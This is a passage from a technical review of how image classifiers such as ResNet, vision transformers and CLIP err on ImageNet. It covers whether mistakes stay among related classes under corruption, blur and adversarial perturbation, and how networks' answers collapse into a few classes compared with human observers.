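Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, examined the confusion matrices of publicly available convolutional networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, on the ImageNet validation set. They rearranged the rows and columns so that similar classes were next to each other. More than 98% of the errors then fell within two large blocks along the diagonal, one for natural things such as plants and animals and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. Most of the errors in each block fell within smaller blocks inside it.

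Arranging the classes in WordNet order gave the same grouping as sorting them by how often a network confuses them. Sorting by confusion tends to produce blocks whatever the data look like, but WordNet order does not depend on the errors, so the grouping is unlikely to be just a product of the sorting. The networks received no information about the WordNet hierarchy in training.

Each block covers roughly half the classes, so a random wrong answer would stay in the right block about half the time, which makes the 98% figure less impressive than it sounds. The test is also coarse, since a husky labelled "starfish" passes it. The order in which the blocks formed is more informative. When Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet, the large blocks were visible after one pass through the training images. Subgroups emerged during the second pass, and by the end of training most confusions were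 within narrow groups.

In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022) tested 253 ImageNet classes that fall into ten superclasses: birds, boats, cars, cats, dogs, fruit, fungi, insects, monkeys and trucks. One ResNet-18 that chose only among the superclasses was right 96.52% of the time, while another that chose among all 253 classes was right 71.18% of the time. The researchers concluded that most mistakes stay within a superclass.

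The conclusion is plausible, but the two figures come from separately trained networks, and neither measures how many of the second network's errors crossed a superclass boundary. If the second network crossed boundaries as often as the first, about 3.5 of its 28.8 points of error would be crossings, and 88% of its errors would stay within the correct superclass. In the same experiment, Wen and colleagues also trained a specialist network for each superclass and sent every test image to the right specialist, which made crossings impossible. Accuracy rose only to 75.07%, so about 87% of the original error remained. This estimate is similar but also indirect, because the specialists learned from different sets of images.

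Either way, the share is far above chance. Given how the errors divide among the ten superclasses, random wrong answers would fall in the correct superclass about 31% of the time. That baseline is high because 116 of the 253 classes are dogs. Wen and colleagues' accuracies for each superclass imply that about 58% of the 253-class network's errors were on dog photographs, so the result is largely about dog breeds.

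Dogs also raise the 96.52% figure. It falls to 92.4% when the ten superclasses count equally, and for trucks it is only 78.9%. But even when the superclass network chose the wrong superclass, it often chose a related one. It labelled 17.7% of trucks as cars and 3.8% of cats as dogs. It also labelled 5.1% of fruit as insects, perhaps because photographs of insects often contain plants.

### What kinds of mistake remain

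In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) individually reviewed the mistakes of two of the most accurate models of that year, ViT-3B (a vision transformer with three billion parameters) and Greedy Soups (which averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks). The images came from a set of 20,000 validation photographs for which earlier researchers had tried to list every valid label. ViT-3B made 676 apparent mistakes on them, but a panel of five reviewers decided that 298 of these (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was correct or debatable or there was a problem with the original label.

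The panel sorted the remaining mistakes into four types. In the first, a fine-grained error, the model confuses two similar classes. In the second, the photograph shows something that isn't on the class list, and the model gives the nearest class that is, as when it labelled a chinchilla "hamster". In the third, a spurious correlation, the model gives an answer that the surroundings suggest, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and monitor but no computer in view. In the fourth, the object is an unusual example of its class, like the stove that ViT-3B labelled "hamper".

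| | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed mistakes | 378 | 249 |
| Fine-grained | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Fine-grained, object not on the class list | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Untypical example | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Major mistakes, of any type | 40.7% | 35.7% |

The panel also rated each mistake as major or minor. A major mistake is one that a person who understands the class definitions would find obviously wrong, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, is minor. Spurious correlations and atypical examples together account for 21.7% of ViT-3B's mistakes, but 40.7% of all its mistakes were major. At least 19% of its mistakes were therefore major even though the predicted class was similar to the correct one.

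WordNet distance matches the panel's judgments only loosely. The panel called 80.9% of errors fine-grained when the true and predicted classes shared a parent, and still 54.3% when they were three levels apart. It also called a mix-up of goblet and vase fine-grained, though they are four levels apart. Average WordNet distance therefore probably overstates how far off some of these answers are.

Vasudevan and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which classes ViT-3B confused. Most confused pairs occurred once or twice, and the most frequent, such as American chameleon and green lizard, occurred five times. The ResNet-152, by contrast, classified almost every noisy image as "bottle".

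The review is limited because the reviewers could see the model's answer when they judged similarity, and because they had no chance baseline. It also covers only two models, both exceptionally accurate, and their few remaining errors may not resemble those of ordinary networks.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) addressed the second limit in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* by replacing the panel with fixed rules, which they applied to 962 models, from AlexNet to transformers pre-trained on billions of images. They grouped most of the thousand classes into 161 superclasses, based on whether an untrained person could reasonably confuse the members. Their procedure first sets aside answers that are right under overlapping class definitions or that name another object in the picture. It then labels an error fine-grained if the answer is in the same superclass as a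 correct label. Otherwise, it checks the panel's other three error types in turn, and errors that fit none of them count as unexplained failures. If several explanations fit, the rules choose the mildest.

Fine-grained errors made up up to 88% of the remaining errors on organisms and 50% on artefacts, depending on the model. Both shares are far higher than chance would produce. The largest superclass has 31 classes, so about 3% of the possible wrong answers for a photograph from that group are related classes, and the share is smaller for most classes.

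The rules identify some types of mistake more reliably than others. They matched the human panel's category for 192 of the 242 ViT-3B mistakes that the panel had called fine-grained, but for only 7 of the 52 it had attributed to spurious correlations. The fine-grained share is therefore fairly reliable, but the breakdown of the remaining mistakes is approximate.

### Why animals and artefacts differ

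The gap between 88% and 50% could mean that networks have learned more about how animals are related than about how artefacts are, or it could have simpler causes. Animal classes have more near neighbours, since organism superclasses contain 9.8 classes on average and artefact superclasses contain 5.3. Many of the animals are also hard for people to identify. When Vasudevan and colleagues rescored an earlier test with their corrected labels, the best human labeller reached 99.0% on objects but 95.4% on organisms. ViT-3B had a smaller difference, with 98.1% on objects and 97.4% on organisms.

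Networks can also make more kinds of error on artefact photographs. Peychev and colleagues suspect that many of these photographs are cluttered and contain objects missing from the class list, whereas the list covers the organisms in the test photographs more completely. For the best models, spurious correlations account for up to 15% of the errors on artefacts. Each such error lowers the fine-grained share of errors, even if the network can still tell a cornet from a French horn equally well.

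Annotations of individual images support the same conclusion for dogs. *ImageNet-X* (2022) labels ImageNet images with 16 factors, such as pose, occlusion and lighting, and compares how often each factor appears among a model's errors with how often it appears overall. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, mistakes on dogs were associated with breed differences and the presence of several objects, while unusual poses had little effect.

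### Have the mistakes become milder over the years?

In 2019, Bertinetto and colleagues plotted the errors of well-known ImageNet architectures from several years. The error rate had fallen dramatically, but the distribution of mistake severity, measured by the height of the lowest common ancestor, had hardly changed. Random pairs of images gave a substantially different distribution, so the class list alone does not explain the shape of the error distribution. However, random pairs are a uniform baseline, which can overstate semantic bias.

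Average mistake severity is a poor measure of whether better networks have learned more about how classes are related, because a network that corrects its near misses is left with its more severe mistakes, which raises the average.

The 962-model study by Peychev and colleagues seems to contradict the stagnation, since it found that the share of unexplained failures falls as accuracy rises. For artefacts, the share falls about three times as fast once accuracy on the original labels passes roughly 80%, which is above the standard ResNet-50's 76%. Some of the disagreement may come from the networks covered, and some from the labels. Bertinetto and colleagues scored answers against a single original label. In the 962-model study, up to 60% of the apparent errors named another object that was in the picture, and this share grows as models improve. Such answers can be far from the label in WordNet,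 as "mixing bowl" is for a photograph of eggnog. A better network's apparent mistakes would contain more of these cases, which could keep the average distance from the label high while its real mistakes became milder. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by recalculating the 2019 curves with complete labels.

The hand review gives weaker evidence of improvement. The share of major mistakes was five points lower for Greedy Soups than for ViT-3B, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vasudevan and colleagues also collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. Most older networks, as far back as AlexNet, got 10 to 25 of them right, with little sign of progress over the years. A fine-tuned version of CoCa, a 2022 model trained partly on captioned images, got 42 right.

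Training on captions may partly explain which classes a model confuses. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (Liang and Davis, 2025) compares CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet labels, with vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet. The transformers tended to make more mistakes between distantly related classes, at a height of 7 or above in a class hierarchy of height 13. Liang and Davis attribute the difference to CLIP's training on text.

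That comparison changes several things at once, including the number of training images. Across the 962 models, those pre-trained on larger datasets had fewer unexplained failures at the same accuracy, so the amount of data may matter as much as the language. CLIP also had less opportunity to learn ImageNet's labelling conventions, so it may confuse near-synonymous classes more often, which would make its average mistake milder.

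### How much of the pattern comes from the class list?

Some near misses exist only because ImageNet has two classes where there should be one. Alsallakh and colleagues inspected frequent confusions and found flawed definitions that affect about 5% of the classes. Some classes duplicate each other ("sunglass" and "sunglasses"), some contain others ("mushroom" and "bolete"), and some are parts of others ("wing" and "airplane"). In the 962-model study, overlapping classes accounted for at most 8.5% of apparent errors, too few to produce the overall pattern.

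The effect can be very large for individual classes. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the training images of the class "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. The model labelled 57.2% of them "tabby", 23.8% "tiger" and only 6.9% "tiger cat". Many of the "tiger" answers were correct, because a good part of the class consists of photographs of actual tigers, but each still counts as a mild confusion between two cats.

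Label flaws can also make errors look more semantically distant than they are. For example, "missile" and "projectile" are practically the same class but are on different branches of WordNet. Photographs with several objects, which Kisel and colleagues estimate make up 15% to 21% of the validation set, have a similar effect. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a much more thorough re-annotation, found several valid labels on 33.3% of the images, a wrong original label on about 12% and no object from any ImageNet class on 3.8%. These figures may change slightly because the seven annotators were not wildlife experts and worked with suggestions from models, and a final round of checking was still under way.

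With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for networks trained on ImageNet and by 5% to 6% for multimodal language models. The ImageNet networks may have gained less because they had learned to reproduce ImageNet's labelling mistakes, and answers that matched those mistakes were counted as wrong under the new labels. If so, error patterns from the two kinds of model are hard to compare on the original labels.

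The number of near-identical classes probably matters more than any of these flaws. In the ten-superclass experiment, merging the 116 breeds into one "dog" class would remove roughly half of the 253-class network's errors, if its dog errors stay among dogs as often as the superclass network's accuracy suggests. The remaining errors would look much less semantic, even though the network had not changed. A raw share such as 88% therefore depends on the class list as well as the network, and does not carry over to a dataset with coarser classes.

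Still, the class list does not create the pattern by itself. The 88% and 50% are shares of what remained after Peychev and colleagues set aside overlapping classes and additional objects, and both are far above chance. But these figures can't establish that the errors cluster by meaning rather than appearance, because the 161 superclasses group things that an untrained person might mix up, and those are largely things that look alike.

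Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks to prefer mistakes between closely related classes, once using the real taxonomy and once using a version with its nodes shuffled. The networks trained with the shuffled taxonomy made much more distant mistakes than those trained with the real one, with distance measured in each network's own taxonomy. Networks seem to learn relatedness far more easily when related classes share visible features, so much of the semantic bias on clean photographs may reflect visual similarity.

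ImageNet-C reuses the validation photographs and their labels, so the label flaws carry over to corrupted images. Suppose a photograph of a tiger is labeled "tiger cat", and a network predicts "tiger" on the clean copy and "bottle" on a noisy copy. The change is scored as a near error becoming a far one, but the network went from a right answer to a wrong one.

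## Do errors stay among related classes as images degrade?

Most errors probably stay among related classes when images are mildly degraded, but this pattern probably weakens under strong degradation. The direct evidence is limited to one small study, which used three networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels to compare how closely the predicted classes were related to the correct ones when the networks made errors at the standard corruption levels. The remaining evidence comes from other kinds of shift, such as difficult photographs, web images and adversarial attacks.

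A toy calculation shows why errors might spread to less related classes as images degrade. Suppose a network gives a clean photograph of a husky logits of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and 1 for bottle, and a corruption adds independent random noise to each logit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, malamute overtakes husky 24% of the time and bottle overtakes it 0.2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5, the figures are 44% and 29%. A real class list also has far more unrelated classes than related ones, so most wrong answers would soon be unrelated. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real corruptions do not change logits independently and strong noise can make a network assign nearly all images to one class.

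### Mistakes under 19 corruptions

Abreu and colleagues studied whether training could make a network's mistakes milder in difficult conditions. Their example is a household robot, whose owner will forgive it more readily for putting a place mat in the dishwasher than for putting a phone there. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and tested three of them on CIFAR-100-C, with 19 corruptions at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they computed the share of wrong answers that fell in the correct superclass.

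The standard network had 200 epochs of ordinary training, an epoch being one pass through the training images. Another network had 200 epochs of adversarial training, which uses small changes to the pixels calculated to make the network err. Averaged over the training images, its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon} \; L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

$f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image of class $y$, and $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, whose size must stay below $\epsilon$. The loss $L$ is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner step searches for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the network still classifies the changed image correctly. Abreu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1 for this network.

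The third network had staged training, their own method, which brings WordNet into the process:

1. Take a training image, say of an oak, and draw a target class $t$ at random from the five classes closest to "oak" by path similarity. Suppose the draw gives "maple".
2. Change the pixels in ten small steps so that the network leans towards "maple". The result approximates $\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t)$, with $\epsilon = 2.5$.
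3. Label the altered image as half oak and half maple, and update the weights to match.
4. After 200 epochs of this, train for another 100 epochs on ordinary images with ordinary labels.

The mixed label accounts for the size of the changes, since even somewhat smaller changes can alter what a picture seems to show. In one example, the altered pixels gave a ship a visible wheel, and the network classified it as an automobile.

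Simpler versions of the method did not make mistakes milder than the standard network's. With ordinary labels, training towards related targets gave no improvement over that network, whether $\epsilon$ was 1 or 2.5. Mixed labels helped slightly, but the mistakes were still more severe than the standard network's. Only the version that ended with 100 ordinary epochs made milder mistakes, and only on degraded images.

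The table shows on how many of the 19 corruptions each network had the largest share of mistakes in the correct superclass.

| Network | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 | 4 |
| Staged | 8 | 9 |
| Adversarially trained | 0 | 6 |

At level 5, the staged network did better than the standard one on 15 of the 19 corruptions. Across all corruptions combined, it came first at every level except the lowest.

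The 11 to 8 split at level 1 is about what coin tosses would produce. The 15 to 4 split at level 5 is stronger evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if each corruption were an independent toss. But the corruptions are not independent, since several are kinds of noise and several are kinds of blur, so the evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests. Even so, the order of the two networks reversed on at least seven corruptions between level 1 and level 5. A network whose mistakes are the most related on nearly clean images can therefore lose that lead when the images are badly degraded.

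Abreu and colleagues plot the superclass shares, but the results they state in numbers are these counts of corruptions, which only rank the networks. The network that comes first at level 5 could have a share of 40%, which would indicate a strong semantic bias, or a share barely above the 4% (4/99) that random wrong answers would give, which would indicate almost none.

The gain also has several possible causes. The staged network trained for 100 more epochs than the standard one, and most of those epochs took ten times as long. It also learned from WordNet path similarities, which closely track the superclass share used for scoring. No network in the study had ordinary adversarial training followed by 100 ordinary epochs, so part of the gain may come from combining the two kinds of training rather than from the related targets. The paper doesn't mention repeated training runs, which would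 show how much the ranking varies by chance.

Another problem is that the three networks do not err on the same images, and the paper does not give their accuracies, so the staged network may have made fewer far errors or just more near ones. In *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022), several methods had a lower mistake severity than the method proposed there but made many more mistakes at every distance in the hierarchy.

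Even a real reduction in semantic distance may not make a robot safer. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a robot sent to fetch cough syrup. Prescription drugs are closer to cough syrup in meaning than apple juice is, but most people would rather the robot brought the juice.

### The puzzle of adversarially trained networks

On clean images, the adversarially trained network's mistakes were considerably less related to the correct classes than the standard network's. They were also less related on images with strong adversarial changes, the kind of damage it had been trained to resist.

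This surprised Abreu and colleagues because Ilyas and colleagues (2019) had proposed that networks use both robust features, which stay informative when someone tampers slightly with the pixels, and non-robust features, which help with classification but are easy to disrupt and often invisible to people. Adversarial training limits a network to robust features. Since people also rely on visible features, one would expect such a network to make more sensible mistakes.

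They offer two hypotheses. Staged training may align the non-robust features of related classes, so the network can rely on them when a corruption damages the robust ones. Alternatively, non-robust features may be more closely tied to meaning than researchers had assumed, even without special training. Only the second hypothesis explains why the standard network, which had no semantic training, did best on clean images.

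The first hypothesis requires non-robust features to survive a corruption better than robust ones. This seems doubtful for strong noise or blur, which should erase faint patterns early. The adversarially trained network led on no corruption at level 1 but on six at level 5. This suggests that robust features survive some corruptions better, which counts against the hypothesis as a general explanation.

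Differences in accuracy could also play a part. Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on clean images, so this network probably made more mistakes than the standard one. If most of the extra mistakes were between closely related classes, they would have made its average mistake less severe, but its average was more severe. The extra mistakes may instead have been between distantly related classes, although it is impossible to tell without the accuracies.

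Both hypotheses are based on one architecture and one dataset of tiny images. In a 32-by-32 image, changing a few pixels can alter much of the visible object, and the features that count as robust may be different in larger photographs. Abreu and colleagues also suggest repeating the experiment with an arbitrary taxonomy, which would show whether the method depends on related classes looking alike.

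Some separate evidence suggests that training with a hierarchy helps on corrupted images. *All Mistakes Are Not Equal* (2022) tested networks trained to give each image several labels, using a loss that accounts for the class hierarchy. Under twelve corruptions, these networks had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than networks trained with the usual loss. That score measures how well a network separates correct labels from incorrect ones, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors were closer in meaning. The paper also averages the score over the five levels, so it doesn't show whether the benefit changed with the level.

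### Difficult photographs

Peychev and colleagues also used their automatic method to sort errors on ImageNet-A, a collection of unedited photographs that ResNet-50 networks had misclassified. Fine-grained errors made up at most 47% of the errors on organisms, compared with up to 88% on the standard validation set. Even for the best models, the rules accounted for at most about half of the errors on ImageNet-A.

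Part of this drop arises because ImageNet-A's creators chose its 200 classes to avoid confusions between similar ones. The two percentages were also calculated slightly differently. For the validation set, Peychev and colleagues first removed answers that named another object in the picture, but they skipped this step for ImageNet-A because its photographs are meant to show only one object. The drop from 88% to 47% therefore can't be used to estimate how difficult images affect a network's semantic bias.

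The differences between models on ImageNet-A are more informative, because all the models were tested on the same photographs. Of the 962 models, 801 scored below 30% accuracy. The fine-grained share of errors rose steadily with accuracy. The number of fine-grained errors on organisms also rose at first, but fell among the most accurate models. As models improve, their distant errors on these photographs seem to become fine-grained errors first and correct answers later.

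If degrading an image takes a single network through the same stages in reverse, confusions with related classes should increase at first, and confusions with unrelated classes should replace them later. The comparison between models makes this plausible but does not test it, because a strong network may not behave on degraded images as a weak network does on clear ones.

### Cats from the web

*Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild* (2023) tested classifiers on images from Google searches for nine kinds of cat and for "cat" itself. The researchers kept about 50 images for each term without checking them. They scored the errors with three similarity measures (WordNet path, Leacock-Chodorow and Wu-Palmer) and with the share of wrong labels that were siblings of the correct class, meaning that they had the same parent category.

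The published sibling shares are probably too low. ResNet-50 misclassified half of the tabby pictures. It labelled 32% of those errors "tiger cat" and 24% "Egyptian cat", but the study reports a sibling share of 24%, so it must have counted only the Egyptian cats. ImageNet's tiger cat is a domestic cat and should also count as a sibling of the tabby. WordNet also has a wild species of the same name, and the researchers' lookup may have returned that entry instead.

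A similar fault seems to affect the lynx class. One vision transformer labelled 80% of its misclassified lynxes as tabbies or Egyptian cats and the rest as timber wolves. These errors had an average Wu-Palmer similarity of only 0.09, compared with 0.76 for the model's errors on tabbies. The cats are close together in WordNet, so the low score is almost certainly wrong. "Lynx" is also the name of a text browser, and a lookup that used that meaning would produce a score about this low.

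The lists of frequent wrong labels avoid both problems. For tabbies, "tiger cat" and "Egyptian cat" made up 52% to 88% of the mistakes of eight networks trained on ImageNet. If all 999 wrong classes were equally likely, these two would account for 0.2% of mistakes. Errors on these pictures were therefore still strongly related to the correct class, though each percentage is based on about 20 to 30 mistakes.

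The errors for the Egyptian cats followed a much less clear pattern. Their most frequent wrong label was usually "Mexican hairless", a dog breed with a thin, nearly bare body and similar ears. Other pictures got labels such as "comic book", "mask" and "web site". Some of the images were drawings or photographs of cat souvenirs, so a few of these labels may describe the picture better than the search term.

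CLIP predicted "Madagascar cat", ImageNet's name for the ring-tailed lemur, for 40% of the tabbies it got wrong and for two-thirds of the misclassified pictures from the search for "cat". CLIP compares images with the names of classes, so the word "cat" in the lemur's name probably caused these errors, even though WordNet groups lemurs with primates.

The study did not test the same networks on ordinary ImageNet cats in the same way, so it cannot show whether web pictures make errors less related to the correct class. Several well-known networks, including DenseNet and Inception, also got every picture wrong, even though ResNet-50 recognised 90% of the Siamese cats. A mistake in preparing the images for those networks is a more likely explanation than a real difference of that size.

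### Wrong labels of adversarial images

Unlike the corruptions in ImageNet-C, adversarial attacks are changes that an algorithm designs to cause errors. They are useful here because researchers can start with images that networks classify correctly and see which classes the networks predict after the attack. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 validation images that seven networks, ranging from AlexNet to two vision transformers, all classified correctly. They attacked the images with two standard methods and collected 289,244 cases in which an image designed to fool one network also fooled another.

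Each attack aimed to make the network it was designed for predict a particular class. The other network often predicted neither that class nor the correct one. These errors reflect the second network's own tendencies more than the attacker's choice of target.

In 71% of the cases, the attack changed the fooled network's prediction to one of the five classes that the network had ranked highest for the clean image. The correct class ranked first, so each of these errors was one of only four classes, out of 999 possible wrong ones.

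Many of these runners-up were related to the correct class. Ozbulak and colleagues counted how often the wrong label was in the same group of the ImageNet hierarchy as the correct one. The last column of the table gives the share expected if every wrong class were equally likely.

| Group | Classes | Wrong labels in the same group | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
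| Artefacts | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Structures | 57 | 41.8% | 5.6% |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9% | 2.6% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

At the top of the WordNet hierarchy, organisms and artefacts hardly differ in how often errors stay among related classes. In smaller groups of similar size, such as canines and devices, errors on organisms stay among related classes more often. Errors on mechanisms are barely more related than chance would produce. WordNet groups mechanisms by function, and objects with related functions need not look alike, whereas most dogs do. The gap between organisms and artefacts also exists on clean photographs, so the attacks did not create it.

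It was also easier to make the network misclassify images from classes with close relatives on the class list. Each dog photograph produced 21 successful adversarial images on average, compared with 15 for all images and 13 for devices. Corruptions may have a similar effect. If so, a mild corruption would cause most of its new errors in classes with many close relatives, and the share of all errors that stay among related classes could rise even if the network had become no better at recognising dogs.

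The attacks stopped as soon as a network misclassified the image, or when they reached a limit on the number of attempts. The errors therefore mostly come from images that have just crossed the boundary between two classes. This resembles a low corruption level, where the network still has most of the information it needs. At level 5 of ImageNet-C, the noise or blur is usually far stronger than needed to cause an error, and the class ranked second on the clean image may not come first. In the toy husky example, malamute was likewise far ahead of bottle under small disturbances but only modestly ahead under large ones.

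### What recent studies measure

No one appears to have published mistake severity or the share of errors that stay within the correct superclass at each ImageNet-C corruption level, either for ordinary classifiers or for vision-language models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure more than accuracy, but they do not measure how close a wrong answer is to the correct class.

*Uniformity First* (2025) tested OpenCLIP on ImageNet-C and reported accuracy, entropy and several properties of the model's image and text embeddings. Naming the corruption in the prompt, as in "a photo of a dog corrupted by fog", did not restore the lost performance. Measuring how closely the wrong labels relate to the correct ones would show whether the model still mistook a foggy dog for another breed of dog rather than for something unrelated.

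In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to the necessary design. They gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about images with 19 corruptions at five levels. They separated the questions each model had answered correctly on clean images from those it had answered incorrectly, and tracked whether changes of answer persisted at higher levels. Mild corruptions sometimes raised accuracy, partly through unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones. A study of semantic bias could use the same tracking to separate new errors from those already made on clean images. However, a model can choose a related wrong answer only if the question includes one among its options.

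*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 on specialised collections such as photographs of bird species. Under the strongest of three blurs, the accuracy of a linear classifier built on InternVL3 fell from 69.4% to 40.0%, while InternVL3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same birds fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. The blur clearly damaged the information the linear classifier used to tell species apart. But every class in that test is a bird, so every error counts as related, and the result can't show how much blur it takes for a model to mistake a bird for something else.

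An existing method could measure this. Liang and Davis computed mistake severity for CLIP on clean ImageNet. With one set of prompts, CLIP reached 76.6% accuracy and its mistakes had an average height of 5.32 in the class hierarchy. Repeating the calculation on the corrupted copies would show how this average changes across the five corruption levels, although the average alone would be hard to interpret.

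Level 5, the highest severity in ImageNet-C, may need separate treatment. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal image representations, leaves it out because it changes the images too drastically. CLIP's performance dropped visibly from level 3 under Gaussian noise and from level 4 under shot noise. If an image no longer shows enough to identify a dog, an unrelated answer reveals little about whether the network has learned that dogs are alike. But a study that stops at level 4 would miss the range in which errors are most likely to spread beyond related classes.

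## When do errors collapse into a few classes, and do people err the same way?

Under strong noise or blur, networks trained only on clean photographs often give most images the same few labels. People spread their answers to the same images much more evenly. Training on a distortion largely removes this collapse for that distortion. It is less clear how far newer models differ from people, because the comparisons use far more trials for people than for models.

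### Response entropy

Response entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its answers over the available classes. If $q_k$ is the share of all answers that go to class $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

If a classifier uses all 16 categories equally often, each $q_k$ is 1/16 and each term contributes $\frac{1}{16} \times 4$ bits, so $H$ is 4 bits, the maximum. $H$ is 0 bits for a classifier that always gives the same answer, 1 bit for one that splits its answers equally between "dog" and "bird", and 2.95 bits for one that answers "bottle" half the time and uses the other 15 categories equally.

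The entropy measure only makes sense on a test set with the same number of images in each category. Even there, a perfect classifier and a random guesser both score 4 bits, so high entropy does not mean high accuracy.

Response entropy can also miss a sink class when most answers are correct. The invented network B from the first section put 97 of its 120 errors on "bottle", yet its response entropy is 1.84 bits out of a possible 2, because its many correct answers were evenly spread across the classes. Over wrong answers alone, the entropy is 1.00 bits for network B and 1.78 bits for network A.

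### People and three networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared response entropy in people and in three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs: ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. Most of the twelve experiments had five or six observers and up to eight levels of distortion. The distortions included noise, blur, low contrast, rotation and "eidolons", which displace parts of the image until its structure is lost.

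People used the 16 categories about equally often throughout. The entropy of the networks' answers fell as the distortion grew, meaning that the answers became concentrated in fewer categories, and the favoured categories changed from one distortion to another. Geirhos and colleagues calculated the entropy for each person separately and then averaged the results. Pooling the answers of one person who favours "cat" and another who favours "boat" would make both look less biased than they are.

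The task may have helped people spread their answers across classes. Observers had instructions to guess when unsure, and they saw all 16 icons after every image. Someone who had clicked "bottle" ten times in a row could notice this and choose something else. A network classifies each image without any record of its earlier answers. High human entropy on nearly unrecognisable images may therefore reflect a sensible way of guessing as much as better vision.

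But guessing strategy can't explain the whole difference. Geirhos and colleagues also simulated a ResNet-50 that sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable category. They flattened the probabilities by raising the temperature, the number that divides the logits, until the answers were as evenly spread as people's. At a moderate level of uniform noise, this reduced the network's accuracy to below 10%, while people were right 75% of the time.

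### Could the scoring have produced the sinks?

Geirhos and colleagues summed the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in each category, which favours "dog" when a network's output is nearly flat, because "dog" contains many classes. This bias cannot explain why ResNet-152 usually answered "bottle" under strong uniform noise. Suppose "dog" has 110 classes and "bottle" has 10. A flat output would give "dog" eleven times the total probability of "bottle". "Bottle" could win only if its classes had, on average, more than eleven times the probability of the dog classes, which cannot happen when the output is nearly flat.

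The networks' uncertainty supports the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues measured the entropy of the probabilities over all 1,000 classes for each image. Unlike response entropy, this measure describes a single prediction. Under uniform noise, all three networks became more certain again at some of the higher levels.

The result for phase noise is less certain because ResNet-152 favoured "dog" and "bird", which both contain many ImageNet classes. Its uncertainty also rose roughly in step with the distortion, as it would have to if the preference were an artefact of summing the probabilities within each category. Averaging them instead would show how much of the preference remains.

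Another scoring decision also affects "bottle": Geirhos and colleagues ignored all ImageNet classes outside the 16 categories. If a network gave "jellyfish" a probability of 90%, the bottle classes 1% in total, and each of the other 15 categories less than 1%, its answer would still count as "bottle". "Bottle" may therefore have been the most probable answer only among the 16 categories.

Collapse can occur even when no probabilities are summed and no classes are discarded. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) used eight easily recognised classes, such as butterfly, dolphin and llama. They replaced the last layer of three pre-trained networks with one that had one output per class, and fine-tuned each network on 25 clean photographs per class. At high levels of noise or blur, the networks tended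 to predict one class whatever the image showed.

Eight people took the same test, seeing each image for 100 milliseconds. They classified 99.3% of the clean images correctly and were much more accurate than the clean-trained networks on distorted ones. The procedure probably overstated the accuracy of collapsed networks. Dodge and Karam showed each image at the strongest distortion first, and if the answer was correct, they counted the image as correct at every weaker level too. A network that always answered "llama" would get credit for every llama image at every level.

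### Training on distorted images

Dodge and Karam also fine-tuned networks on a set of images, half of them distorted at random levels. These networks' confusion matrices were more like the human ones, and their accuracy came close to that of people except at the strongest distortions. The same kinds of network lost their sinks after training on distorted images, so the sinks in this experiment were evidently not a fixed property of the architecture.

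Geirhos and colleagues got a similar result with ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on the 16 categories. Networks trained on distorted images had a response entropy close to 4 bits, even at noise levels where their accuracy was low. So failing to recognise images does not by itself make a network's answers collapse into a few classes.

The accuracy gain did not carry over to unfamiliar noise. Networks trained on every distortion except uniform noise, or every one except salt-and-pepper noise, reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the noise left out, even though the two kinds look much alike to people. Chance is 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%. An even spread of answers after training is therefore good evidence only about the distortions in the training set.

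### How one-sided are the errors?

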